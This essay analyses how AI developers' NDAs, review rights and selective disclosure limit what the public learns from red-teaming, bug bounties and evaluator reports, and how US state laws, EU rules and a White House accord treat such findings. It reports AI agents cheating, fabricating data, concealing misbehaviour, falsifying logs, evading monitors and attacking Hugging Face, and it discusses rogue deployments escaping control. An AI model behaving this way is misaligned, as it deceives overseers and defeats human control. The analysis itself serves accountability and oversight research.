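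The public knows more about the prizes in the private biology bounties than about the results. OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to answer all five of the bounty's questions. On July 9 it made the bounty permanent and published the GPT-5.6 card, but the card omits how many people had entered the earlier rounds and whether anyone had won. Either fact would help readers judge the safeguards. If fifty qualified people had tried for three months and failed, for example, that would be better evidence that the safeguards work than most of the card's percentages.

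Anthropic has shown that a company can publish such figures safely. For its public classifier demonstration in February 2025, it reported how many people took part, how many passed every level and how many of those used a universal jailbreak. Anyone could enter that challenge, but the NDA for Anthropic's private bounty prevents participants from checking or adding to what the company reports about the bounty.

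The forum post recommends that companies study whether their bounties do any good and publish real examples of accepted and rejected reports, with explanations, as far as is safe. The examples would mainly help researchers decide what is worth submitting, but they would also show outsiders how a company distinguishes flaws from oddities.

### Why chosen findings can't reveal the total

Suppose two companies each publish six flaws, with the fixes, in their system cards. Even if testers found six flaws at the first company and 120 at the second, the cards would look equally candid.

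The number a reader sees is the number of flaws found multiplied by the share that the company published:

published flaws = flaws found × share published

When a company publishes six flaws, its testers could have found 6 (if it published all of them), 60 (if it published 10%) or 120 (if it published 5%). Readers can't work out the total without knowing what share the company published. More examples don't help, because a company that publishes 30 flaws might have found 30 or 3,000.

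The severity of the published flaws is also a poor guide. Say the second company's 120 flaws include 4 critical, 26 serious and 90 minor ones. If it publishes only six minor ones, readers will conclude that its testers found only minor problems, even though every sentence in its card may be true.

Even a random sample could leave this impression. If the company chose its six flaws at random, they would include no critical flaw about 81% of the time, because critical flaws are rare. To give a reliable picture of its worst findings, a company would therefore have to report all of its critical flaws, or at least their number.

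Silence is also hard to interpret. Imagine a reader who thinks there is a 50% chance that testers found a critical flaw in a new model. The card doesn't mention one. What the reader should believe now depends on how often the company would disclose such a flaw if it had one:

| If the company would disclose a critical flaw... | Chance that there was one, given a silent card |
|---|---|
| Always | 0% |
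| 9 times in 10 | 9% |
| Half the time | 33% |
| Never | 50% |

Of 100 companies like those in the third row, 50 would have a critical flaw, and 25 of those would not disclose it. The other 50 would have nothing to disclose. That leaves 75 system cards that mention no critical flaw, and 25 of them, or one in three, would come from companies that have one.

The reader doesn't know which row applies. The developer's past behaviour is a clue, which is why the evaluators' separate posts are valuable. When METR or SecureBio publishes its own account, readers can check what the developer left out and better judge what its omissions elsewhere mean. They have little such evidence about a company whose testers never publish.

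A developer could solve most of this problem by publishing a few numbers. The GPT-5 card reports 47 findings and 10 notable issues, so readers know how many findings there were and roughly how many OpenAI considered important. Anyone who doubts the sorting can ask about the rest. Readers of the GPT-5.6 card can't do this because it doesn't give comparable counts.

If two teams test the same model separately, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 5 are on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's flaws. If it also found about a quarter of all flaws, the model has roughly 60. The teams found 30 different flaws between them, so about 30 are still undiscovered. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

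The method is rough. It gives too low an estimate when flaws are easy enough to turn up on both lists, or when teams find the same flaws because they use the same tools. It also requires agreement on when two jailbreaks count as one flaw. But four organisations attacked GPT-5.6's safeguards, and OpenAI has their reports. It could publish how many flaws each one found and how many they had in common without naming the organisations or revealing any attacks.

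### Incidents inside the companies

Testers' findings are only part of what developers know about their models' failures. In September 2026, Mother Jones cited an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models got past monitors and guardrails. According to Axios's sources, most of the results were not public and none was known to have caused tangible harm.

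That month OpenAI had disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning model behaviour, such as covering up mistakes, making up data and moving files onto the open internet without permission. It also promised to investigate and report such cases from then on. Days later it added that its agents had interacted in unanticipated ways with US government websites, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission. It didn't consider any of these actions a breach.

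The ratio of six disclosures to tens of thousands of incidents doesn't measure how much the companies conceal. They provoke much of this behaviour deliberately in safety tests, a single weakness can produce thousands of nearly identical incidents, and a monitor can raise false alarms. The six could be the only serious cases or the easiest to explain. A count of incidents by type and severity would show which, but it is among the results the companies haven't published.

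## What developers' review has removed from outside reports

Much of what readers know about the gaps in system cards comes from reports that evaluators publish under their own names. Developers usually review those reports too, and can often remove material from them. METR has been unusually open about these reviews, so nearly every documented case involves METR, and most involve OpenAI. Other evaluators may work under stricter terms without mentioning them.

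METR's earliest tests for developers produced no report that the developers could cut. It examined GPT-4 and Claude under an NDA, with neither a right nor a duty to tell outsiders what it found. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it asked people not to call this work an audit. OpenAI did disclose in its GPT-4 system card that the testers couldn't retrain the model for particular tasks and never had the released version.

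Later agreements let METR publish, on terms that varied from one project to the next.

| Report | What the developer could do | What readers could learn about the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5, August 2025 | OpenAI had to approve the text | A METR employee listed them afterwards |
| METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | OpenAI had to approve the text | METR marked some places where it relied on confidential information |
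| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Four developers could cut their own non-public information or drop out unannounced, but none could block the report | METR noted only the cuts it considered highly relevant to its conclusions |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI had to approve the text | METR gave no list |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | OpenAI could cut any non-public information beyond an agreed outline of the project's scope and terms | Notes in the text, in wording agreed with OpenAI |
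| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring, October 2026 | OpenAI could cut sensitive information from a public summary | The evaluators could not disclose cuts on their own |

The terms did not loosen steadily. METR described the Frontier Risk Report's terms as a meaningful improvement on having to submit reports for approval, but a month later it needed OpenAI's approval again. The two Redwood projects at OpenAI overlapped in the summer of 2026, but only one let the evaluators show readers where OpenAI had made cuts.

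### GPT-5 and the assurance checklist

A capability test can mislead if a model hides its abilities or if the company knows a better way to use it. An outsider can hardly rule out either possibility, so METR sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist", a set of questions that only the company could answer. METR says in its *Progress Report* (2025) that OpenAI's answers made it more confident in its measurements of GPT-5.

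Replying to a reader on the forum LessWrong, METR's Lucas Sato listed what the published report left out:

- details and specific language about the checklist
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI on August 1, six days before it published

Sato wrote that none of these cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought the review was reasonable for a document that METR hadn't intended as formal oversight.

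Most of the items on the list are evidence, though none appears to be a suppressed warning. METR relied partly on OpenAI's answers when it concluded that modest further development beyond GPT-5 was unlikely to produce models that could greatly speed up AI research or sustain themselves without human control. The public got a shortened account of those answers. A regulator would probably ask about the interim report first, because it bears on what OpenAI had heard from METR in the week before it launched GPT-5.

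METR used the checklist again that November for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. This time it published five assumptions behind its assessment and summarized what OpenAI had told it about four of them, for example that OpenAI hadn't directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. For the fifth, METR wrote only that OpenAI had shared confidential information. METR assumed OpenAI's statements were true and had not verified them.

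The fifth assumption supported METR's upper limit on how capable OpenAI's models might become within six months. METR reached that limit in four steps:

1. It estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, within a range of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.
2. It moved this result 60 days into the past, because OpenAI might have used equally capable models internally before the release.
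3. It extended the trend for OpenAI's models forward and took the high end of the projections, which gave 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.
4. It adopted a more cautious limit of 20 hours, which it still considered too low for the dangers it was assessing.

METR chose the 60 days before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject. It later received confidential information that made it more confident in the 20-hour limit. Readers know that METR had this information, but not what it was.

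OpenAI's review left unflattering material in the published report, including the company's November 12 warning that a bug might have affected the version METR was testing and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft on November 14 and published the report five days later, which left little time to argue over wording.

### A veto that OpenAI apparently did not use

METR attached nearly the same footnote to the Codex-Max report and to its post on GPT-5.6 Sol the following June. According to the footnote, METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the company would check for confidential information but not approve or reject conclusions about risk. METR did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. It could publish anything that depended only on public information.

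However, METR acknowledged that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. The contract gave OpenAI more power than it apparently used. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on. An evaluator who trusts an informal understanding can write freely, but she would still know that the company might block her conclusions if they were much worse than it expected.

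There is no public list of cuts to the Sol post. The post is much shorter than the Codex-Max report, which has a dated account of METR's access, excerpts from the model's reasoning, and the number of transcripts METR examined. METR does not say why. OpenAI's review might explain the difference, but so might test results that METR didn't trust or a shortage of time.

The least flattering findings stayed in the post, including Sol's frequent cheating and its attempts to conceal misbehaviour.

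### The silent exit

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape the companies' control. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved the non-public facts that METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report.

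METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines the "silent exit" as a company's option to leave the pilot without any announcement, at any time before it had approved the release of its non-public information. A company could read its private report, dislike it and withdraw without the public learning that it had taken part. The four named companies stayed, but the published report would presumably look the same if a fifth had started and left.

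This option is worse for readers than the exit clause that Charnock and colleagues advised against, under which the public would at least learn that a review had taken place. METR offered the silent exit because it wanted companies to join a process with no precedent, and all four of the largest American developers it named joined. It's impossible to say how many would have joined without that option.

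The companies could also redact or anonymise their own information. METR put a standard sentence at the top of the report saying that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the text said so. METR decided what counted as important and called this a subjective judgment. It disclosed that the companies had removed "a number of interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims, but it didn't consider these removals serious enough to qualify the sentence at the top.

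METR was just as frank about what it had decided not to write. It said that because its work depends on good relationships with companies, it had a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and in some cases refrained from making unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the assessment. It also tried, for the same reason, not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

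METR might have left out claims it couldn't defend even with no company to please, since doing so is ordinary good practice. The missing comparisons between developers are a greater loss. METR had seen internal information from four rival developers, as few others have, and a customer or legislator might reasonably want to know which of them monitored its agents most closely. METR chose not to draw attention to the answer, so no company had to redact it.

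As a courtesy, METR gave the companies a week's notice of a nearly final draft. In response, it made minor edits for accuracy and added some information.

METR's caution about relationships may have made the report less pointed, but the report was still critical. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It thought the agents lacked the means to make such deployments hard to shut down, but expected that to change substantially within months.

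### The Hugging Face report

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face during a security test in July. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other were communicating, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and some succeeded on a small scale.

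The investigators marked many of OpenAI's cuts where they occurred, so this is the best available view of what a developer removes:

- **Quotations from the agents' reasoning.** The private report to OpenAI had more than 100 raw excerpts. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others.
- **The main model's background.** A note records that OpenAI cut some context about how it had trained and used the internal model behind about 95% of the agents.
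- **Numbers.** OpenAI removed various quantities and the method behind one chart. The investigators warn that they may have rounded the chart's figures in a way they are "intentionally not describing".
- **Fragments of the agents' messages.** These include part of the name that one of the leading agents had given itself.

OpenAI cited intellectual property as the reason for most of these cuts. Some of the removed material could well reveal how the company builds or runs its models, but outsiders can't judge that for each item.

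The limit on quotations matters because readers of a paraphrase get the investigators' interpretation and can't form their own. The investigators put paraphrases in special brackets and marked the passages whose meaning they weren't sure of. The dispute is partly about motive, such as whether agents knew they were doing something wrong, and exact words are the best evidence of that. Thirty excerpts are still far more than most evaluators have published.

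Wijk and colleagues also edited "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" after feedback from OpenAI that went beyond redactions. METR's footnote on Sol rules out changes of tone, so OpenAI had more influence on the wording here. Some of the edits may have corrected a misleading impression. The draft isn't public, so outsiders can't compare the versions.

One of the three investigators published a personal account the same week, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence. It called the attack a "major warning shot" that might be the last. The language is stronger than the joint report's, but people write more freely on a personal blog than for two organisations. The agreement with OpenAI at least didn't stop an investigator from publicly drawing an alarming conclusion.

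### Questions the investigators could not ask

The agreed scope kept more out of the Hugging Face report than the redactions did. The investigators and OpenAI settled on seven questions, and OpenAI chose the period, June 26 to July 13. According to OpenAI, agents had been communicating in unauthorised ways since May and continued breaking into the company's systems after July 13. The investigators could not examine the communication before June 26 or the break-ins after July 13.

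They also agreed not to assess several matters:

- whether the attack belonged to a broader pattern
- how the behaviour had arisen in training
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate

OpenAI asked to add one question, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators found that it had, because a large share of its tasks were impossible to complete as instructed, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat. The question was fair and the answer useful, but it was also the question most likely to shift some of the blame away from the model.

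OpenAI cut from the report details of how it had trained the main model, and the agreement excluded the effect of training on the behaviour from the investigation's scope. The investigators also couldn't run the model, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it, even for its own researchers. Readers can at least see these limits, because OpenAI had agreed from the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms.

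A developer that reads a draft can also supply missing evidence, as OpenAI did. On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They complained in their drafts about gaps in the evidence, and OpenAI then gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a much simpler search.

OpenAI saw the investigators' work in time to use it for its own report, but the investigators did not see that report before it came out. They also relied on OpenAI for their tools. METR takes no payment for risk assessments but accepts access and computing credits from developers, according to METR's *Featured Research*. The investigators used about $400,000 of free credits, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol read transcripts that would have taken people far too long to read. Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. The investigators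 warned that it tended to adopt the attackers' point of view, so its summaries may have been too favorable to the attackers.

### A 61-page report and its summary

The hardest case to assess is METR and Redwood's pilot review, disclosed in October, of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They found several weaknesses in it. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

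The evaluators had agreed to give OpenAI all 61 pages and the public only a general post. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relays a CNBC report, they did not intend the pilot to give the public full transparency. A summary may well have been the right format, because details of how to avoid a company's monitoring are among the most dangerous an evaluator can publish. The post appeared ten weeks after the work ended, a normal delay in software.

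The ban on disclosing redactions was more unusual. In the Hugging Face report, the absence of a redaction note is some evidence that nothing important was cut, because the investigators would have tried to mark such a cut. Readers can't draw that inference from the October summary. METR and Redwood could still have objected in private, and they disclosed the restriction itself, so readers know how little they can infer.

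An outsider also can't tell how much of the difference in length came from redaction. The public would see a short, general post whether the evaluators cut 61 pages to a few on their own initiative and OpenAI then removed a single sentence, or OpenAI struck out whole findings.

### Findings that governments held

A government agency has also kept red-teaming results from the public. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. NIST, the American standards agency, ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, Rumman Chowdhury's group. The targets were Meta's Llama model and products from three smaller companies. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the participants found 139 new ways past the systems' safeguards, and NIST never published the completed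 report.

The article draws on WIRED, whose sources said officials withheld the findings to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said publishing such work was very difficult under President Biden too. One participant suspected hostility to research on diversity, and another theory was that the government had turned its attention to weapons of mass destruction. The sources were anonymous, and NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

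None of these explanations involves pressure from the companies tested. Their representatives attended the exercise, so the companies may have learned about many of the 139 flaws while their customers and rivals did not. The study also tested how useful NIST's guidance on AI risks was, and some of the guidance's categories reportedly proved too vague. Publishing that result could have helped other developers without revealing any jailbreaks.

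Whether an agency's findings are published depends as much on its own policy as on its independence from developers. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes evaluations under its own name, so readers can learn its conclusions without a developer's summary. But it also tests unreleased systems under voluntary agreements, and some of its work has reached the public through developers.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a post about their work with the American and British institutes. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that the testers had found a universal jailbreak of Claude so severe that Anthropic rebuilt its safeguards instead of patching them. Anthropic disclosed this itself, which counts against the idea that developers publish only trivial flaws, but it did so after the repair and in a post about successful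 cooperation.

Even careful readers can lose track of who did what when the account comes from the developer. OpenAI wrote that CAISI's team had at first thought the two flaws it found in ChatGPT Agent were useless to an attacker. CyberScoop attributes that misjudgment to OpenAI's engineers. The reporting error is probably the reporter's and is minor, but it makes OpenAI look careless instead of CAISI.

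### What published reports can't settle

The evaluators' assurances are good evidence that developers haven't reversed conclusions already in the drafts. Sato and the Hugging Face investigators made their claims under their own names, and anyone who had seen the drafts could contradict them. Their reports also contain findings that a company would rather not have published. The evaluators had less freedom to give such an assurance about the October summary.

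Critics worry that evaluators face pressure before they have written a draft. One reader, commenting on the summary of the Frontier Risk Report on METR's Substack, argued that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluator." METR's own disclosures support this, as does the Hugging Face investigators' worry about deterring developers, although the investigators stand by their conclusions. METR's openness about the pressure suggests that it isn't trying to mislead people, but the pressure remains.

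Suppose Hana, the pharmacist, reviews a company's chatbot and finds weak evidence that managers ignored an earlier warning. Because the evidence is weak and she hopes to test the next version, she leaves the claim out of her report. The company then reads the report and cuts nothing, so she can truthfully write that it removed nothing important. If she had expected never to work with the company again, she might have spent another week checking the claim.

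Missing reports can also mislead readers, even if every published sentence is accurate. Ten companies might agree to reviews that let them withdraw without public notice. If eight reviews go well and the two companies whose reviews find serious problems withdraw, readers see eight good results out of eight instead of eight out of ten. Comparing the eight reports more closely wouldn't reveal the problem, because the evidence is in the two unpublished reports.

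The effect of developers' review is hard to isolate by comparing METR's reports with and without company involvement, because the two groups cover different companies' models. METR's *Evaluation reports*, a list that runs from September 2024 to November 2025, labels eight of its 11 entries as partnerships, all on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It labels the other three as having no company involvement, and those cover only Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. If METR wrote more bluntly about the Chinese models, the reason could be the models themselves, the smaller amount of evidence it had, or the absence of a relationship to protect.

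It would be fairer to compare two teams testing the same released model, one under an agreement and one without. But the second team couldn't see the raw reasoning, the internal incidents or the company's confidential answers, which are the subjects where a developer has the most to remove in review.

The most direct test would be to have someone with no stake in the outcome compare the drafts with the published versions. The drafts may still exist. OpenAI received the 61 pages and the version of the Hugging Face report with more than 100 excerpts, and each of the four companies in the May pilot received a private report. A government body with access to both sets could count the changes and sort them by whether they protected secrets, corrected errors or softened criticism.

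That comparison would not reveal a claim that an evaluator never drafted. OpenAI's November terms with Apollo have the same limit. They let Apollo explain how a redaction affects its conclusions, but they don't cover claims that Apollo leaves out itself. Finding those claims would require asking evaluators what they decided not to write, and the answers would be more useful if developers couldn't respond by inviting someone else next time.

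## What the law requires developers to publish

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require developers to publish some safety information and report more to officials. These duties apply whatever a developer's contracts say, but they barely affect the NDAs that bind testers. None of the main AI safety laws makes developers routinely hand over evaluators' drafts, which a government body would need in order to check how they differ from the published reports.

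### The three state laws

California's law came first. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, was signed by the governor on September 29, 2025, effective January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, takes effect the same day, but its main duties start a year later. Its definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

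All three cover "frontier" models, meaning those whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, and put the heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They mainly address "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. Risk from information that is already public in much the same form doesn't count.

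This definition excludes many of the flaws testers look for. For example, the chatbot in Hana's first finding, which gives out overdose instructions, could cause deaths one at a time for years without meeting it.

### What goes on the website

The state laws require a large developer to publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risk, including how it approaches "using third parties" to assess that risk and its safeguards. Only Illinois also requires the developer to hire a third party, for a yearly audit.

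Any frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Most of the compulsory contents are basic, such as the release date and the supported languages. A large developer must add summaries of:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk under the framework
- the results of those assessments
- "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved"
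- other steps it took to follow the framework

A system card that includes all this satisfies the law. Only the third item mentions outside testers, and a sentence such as "two outside organisations tested the model for biological risks" would probably be enough. None of the three laws defines "third-party evaluator", so a company could reasonably leave out its bounty participants. If outside tests form part of an assessment under the framework, the company must summarise the results, but it doesn't have to count the flaws or say who found them. The OpenAI cards discussed earlier already go further.

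Under these laws, a developer that gives an evaluator access to an unreleased model has not "deployed" it, so it does not yet have to publish a transparency report. If the developer only ever uses the model internally, it never has to publish one.

### What only officials see

Large developers must send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents". Three of the four kinds involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

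The internal-use summaries and incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. The public will get yearly reports with anonymised totals of incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. New York's office can also write new rules on what must be published, for example after an incident, so developers may have to publish more than the RAISE Act's text now requires.

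The table compares the state laws with the EU's rules.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 for incident reports; January 1, 2028 for frameworks and audits | August 2, 2025; fines possible from August 2, 2026 |
| Public gets | Framework and a report on each new model | The same | The same, plus a yearly audit report | Summary of training content; under the Code of Practice, some risk summaries |
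| Officials get | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk | The same | The same | Technical documentation on request, incident reports and, under the Code, full risk reports |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

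The Illinois Act sets no separate start date for transparency reports. On a plain reading, developers must publish them from 2027, when the rest of the Act takes effect, but the reports must summarise assessments under a framework that isn't compulsory until 2028.

### What developers may cut

Developers may redact the documents they publish under the state laws where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

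Amodei's offer to embedded evaluators would let a company cut anything commercially sensitive. Trade secrets are a narrower category, so a company might struggle to justify cutting a launch schedule, for example, from a statutory report. But the statutory limits on redaction apply only to documents that the law requires the developer to publish. They don't cover a report that METR writes under a private agreement, where redactions depend on the contract.

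All three laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A company could break this rule by writing that no tester had got past its biological safeguards when one had, but it probably would not break the rule by writing nothing about the matter.

### Illinois's audit

McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) calls Illinois's audit requirement the first of its kind. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York's bill originally required audits too, but legislators dropped the requirement.

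From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. It is unclear whether a business partnership like the one between Anthropic and Accenture would count as a financial interest. The auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may require confidentiality and restrict note-taking.

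The auditor's report must cover compliance, material deviations, internal controls, methods and conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer chooses what to redact but can't veto an unfavorable finding, because the auditor decides the report's conclusions.

In Illinois, state officials, like the public, are entitled only to the redacted report, although Brundage and colleagues propose that regulators receive full audit reports in some cases. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards, so a court might be able to obtain it.

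The auditor's job is to check whether the company followed the Act and its own framework, not to look for jailbreaks. If the company committed in its framework to fix severe jailbreaks within a week but took three months, the auditor should report a material deviation. If the company made no specific commitment, the auditor may have nothing to report.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them adversarially, report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and keep technical documentation that describes any internal or external red-teaming. The AI Office can demand this documentation, but developers don't have to publish it. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market in August 2025 into compliance.

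The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Charnock and colleagues point out that signatories must, with some exceptions, have qualified independent evaluators test their models. Signatories send the AI Office a full report on each model's risks. They publish summaries of it only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

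The Code also limits how long a company can keep an evaluator quiet. Signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to models after release and may not retaliate against them, by legal or technical means, for testing or publishing. The evaluators must follow the company's disclosure policy, but the policy can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of a finding, unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary. This is closer to the fixed delay used in software than anything in the American laws. It's unclear whether the limit helps bounty participants, since a company could say they aren't among the evaluators it admitted under the Code.

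### What an NDA cannot forbid

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making or enforcing contracts that stop a "covered employee" from disclosing information to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. The law doesn't protect disclosures to a newspaper.

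A covered employee is "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The definition doesn't mention contractors, consultants or bounty participants. It also doesn't specify the employer, so a METR employee embedded at a developer might argue that she qualifies. But the rest of the provision refers to notices in the developer's workplaces and to people with authority over the employee, which suggests that legislators meant the developer's own staff.

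The version of the Illinois bill that preceded final passage contained nearly the same ban, with the same definition, and Davis Wright Tremaine lists whistleblower duties among the enacted law's features. New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent. MultiState reports that an earlier amendment removed its whistleblower protections.

Some older laws protect people whom these laws don't cover. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, nobody can be held liable under trade secret law for confidentially telling a government official or lawyer a secret solely to report a suspected violation of law. This protects contractors too, but it may not defeat a claim for breach of an NDA. A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule forbids anyone to use a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from reporting a possible securities violation. The EU's whistleblower directive protects self-employed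 people and contractors as well as employees, and has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It only protects people who learned of the breach through work, so a hobbyist who joined a bounty program might not qualify.

All of these protect someone who reports a suspected breach of the law. A model flaw by itself usually isn't one.

In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's staff agreements illegally discouraged employees from approaching regulators. The complaint did not cover outside testers, and it is unclear whether the SEC acted on it.

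### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

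The signatories agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses the same thing from outside.
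4. An independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The third layer could give outside reviewers a regular role at all six companies. But their reports go to the board committee, and the four clauses don't mention publishing them. The clauses also don't specify who controls the wording, what a company may cut, or whether the public or the government would learn that a review had taken place, so a signatory could keep every review secret and still comply with all four.

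Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The companies promised to meet and set standards, which could eventually include rules on publication, and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". In its current form, the accord couldn't replace the state laws. Illinois, for instance, accepts federal rules in place of its own only if they require equivalent incident reports and audits.

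### One jailbreak under each law

Suppose that in March 2028 Hana joins a private bounty, signs its NDA, and finds a universal jailbreak that gets a released model to give detailed answers on biological weapons. The company blocks the jailbreak three weeks later, and there is no known case of anyone using it to cause harm. Would the law require the company to tell anyone?

- **California.** Probably not. This isn't a critical safety incident, because nobody was hurt and the model didn't deceive its developer. A new filter probably doesn't make a substantially modified model either, and the company's own framework sets the criteria for that. The next model's transparency report would have to reflect the jailbreak only if it affected the results of a risk assessment under the framework, and then only in summary.
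- **New York.** The same, unless the state's office has by then used its power to require more.
- **Illinois.** The company needn't report the jailbreak to the state. The auditor might come across it and mention it if the company's response broke a promise in its framework, and readers would see whatever survived redaction.
- **European Union.** The jailbreak isn't a serious incident without serious harm. If it undermined the company's case that the model's risks were acceptable, a signatory of the Code might have to update its report to the AI Office. The public would probably not see the update.
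- **White House Accord.** The board committee might hear of it, but nobody outside the company would have to.

If Hana had found the jailbreak before release, in a test that was part of the company's biological risk assessment, the company would have had to summarise the assessment's results in its first transparency report. Even then, it could have written simply that outside testers had found weaknesses and that it had since addressed them.

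Hana could try to report her finding to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must accept incident reports from the public. But the office has to review only developers' reports, and her finding doesn't meet the definition of an incident. Nothing in SB 53 stops the company from enforcing her NDA. The company employee who reads her report and decides how to respond has more protection. If that employee reasonably believed that the company was ignoring a catastrophic danger, they could take the jailbreak to the attorney general, and the company could not lawfully use a contract to stop them.
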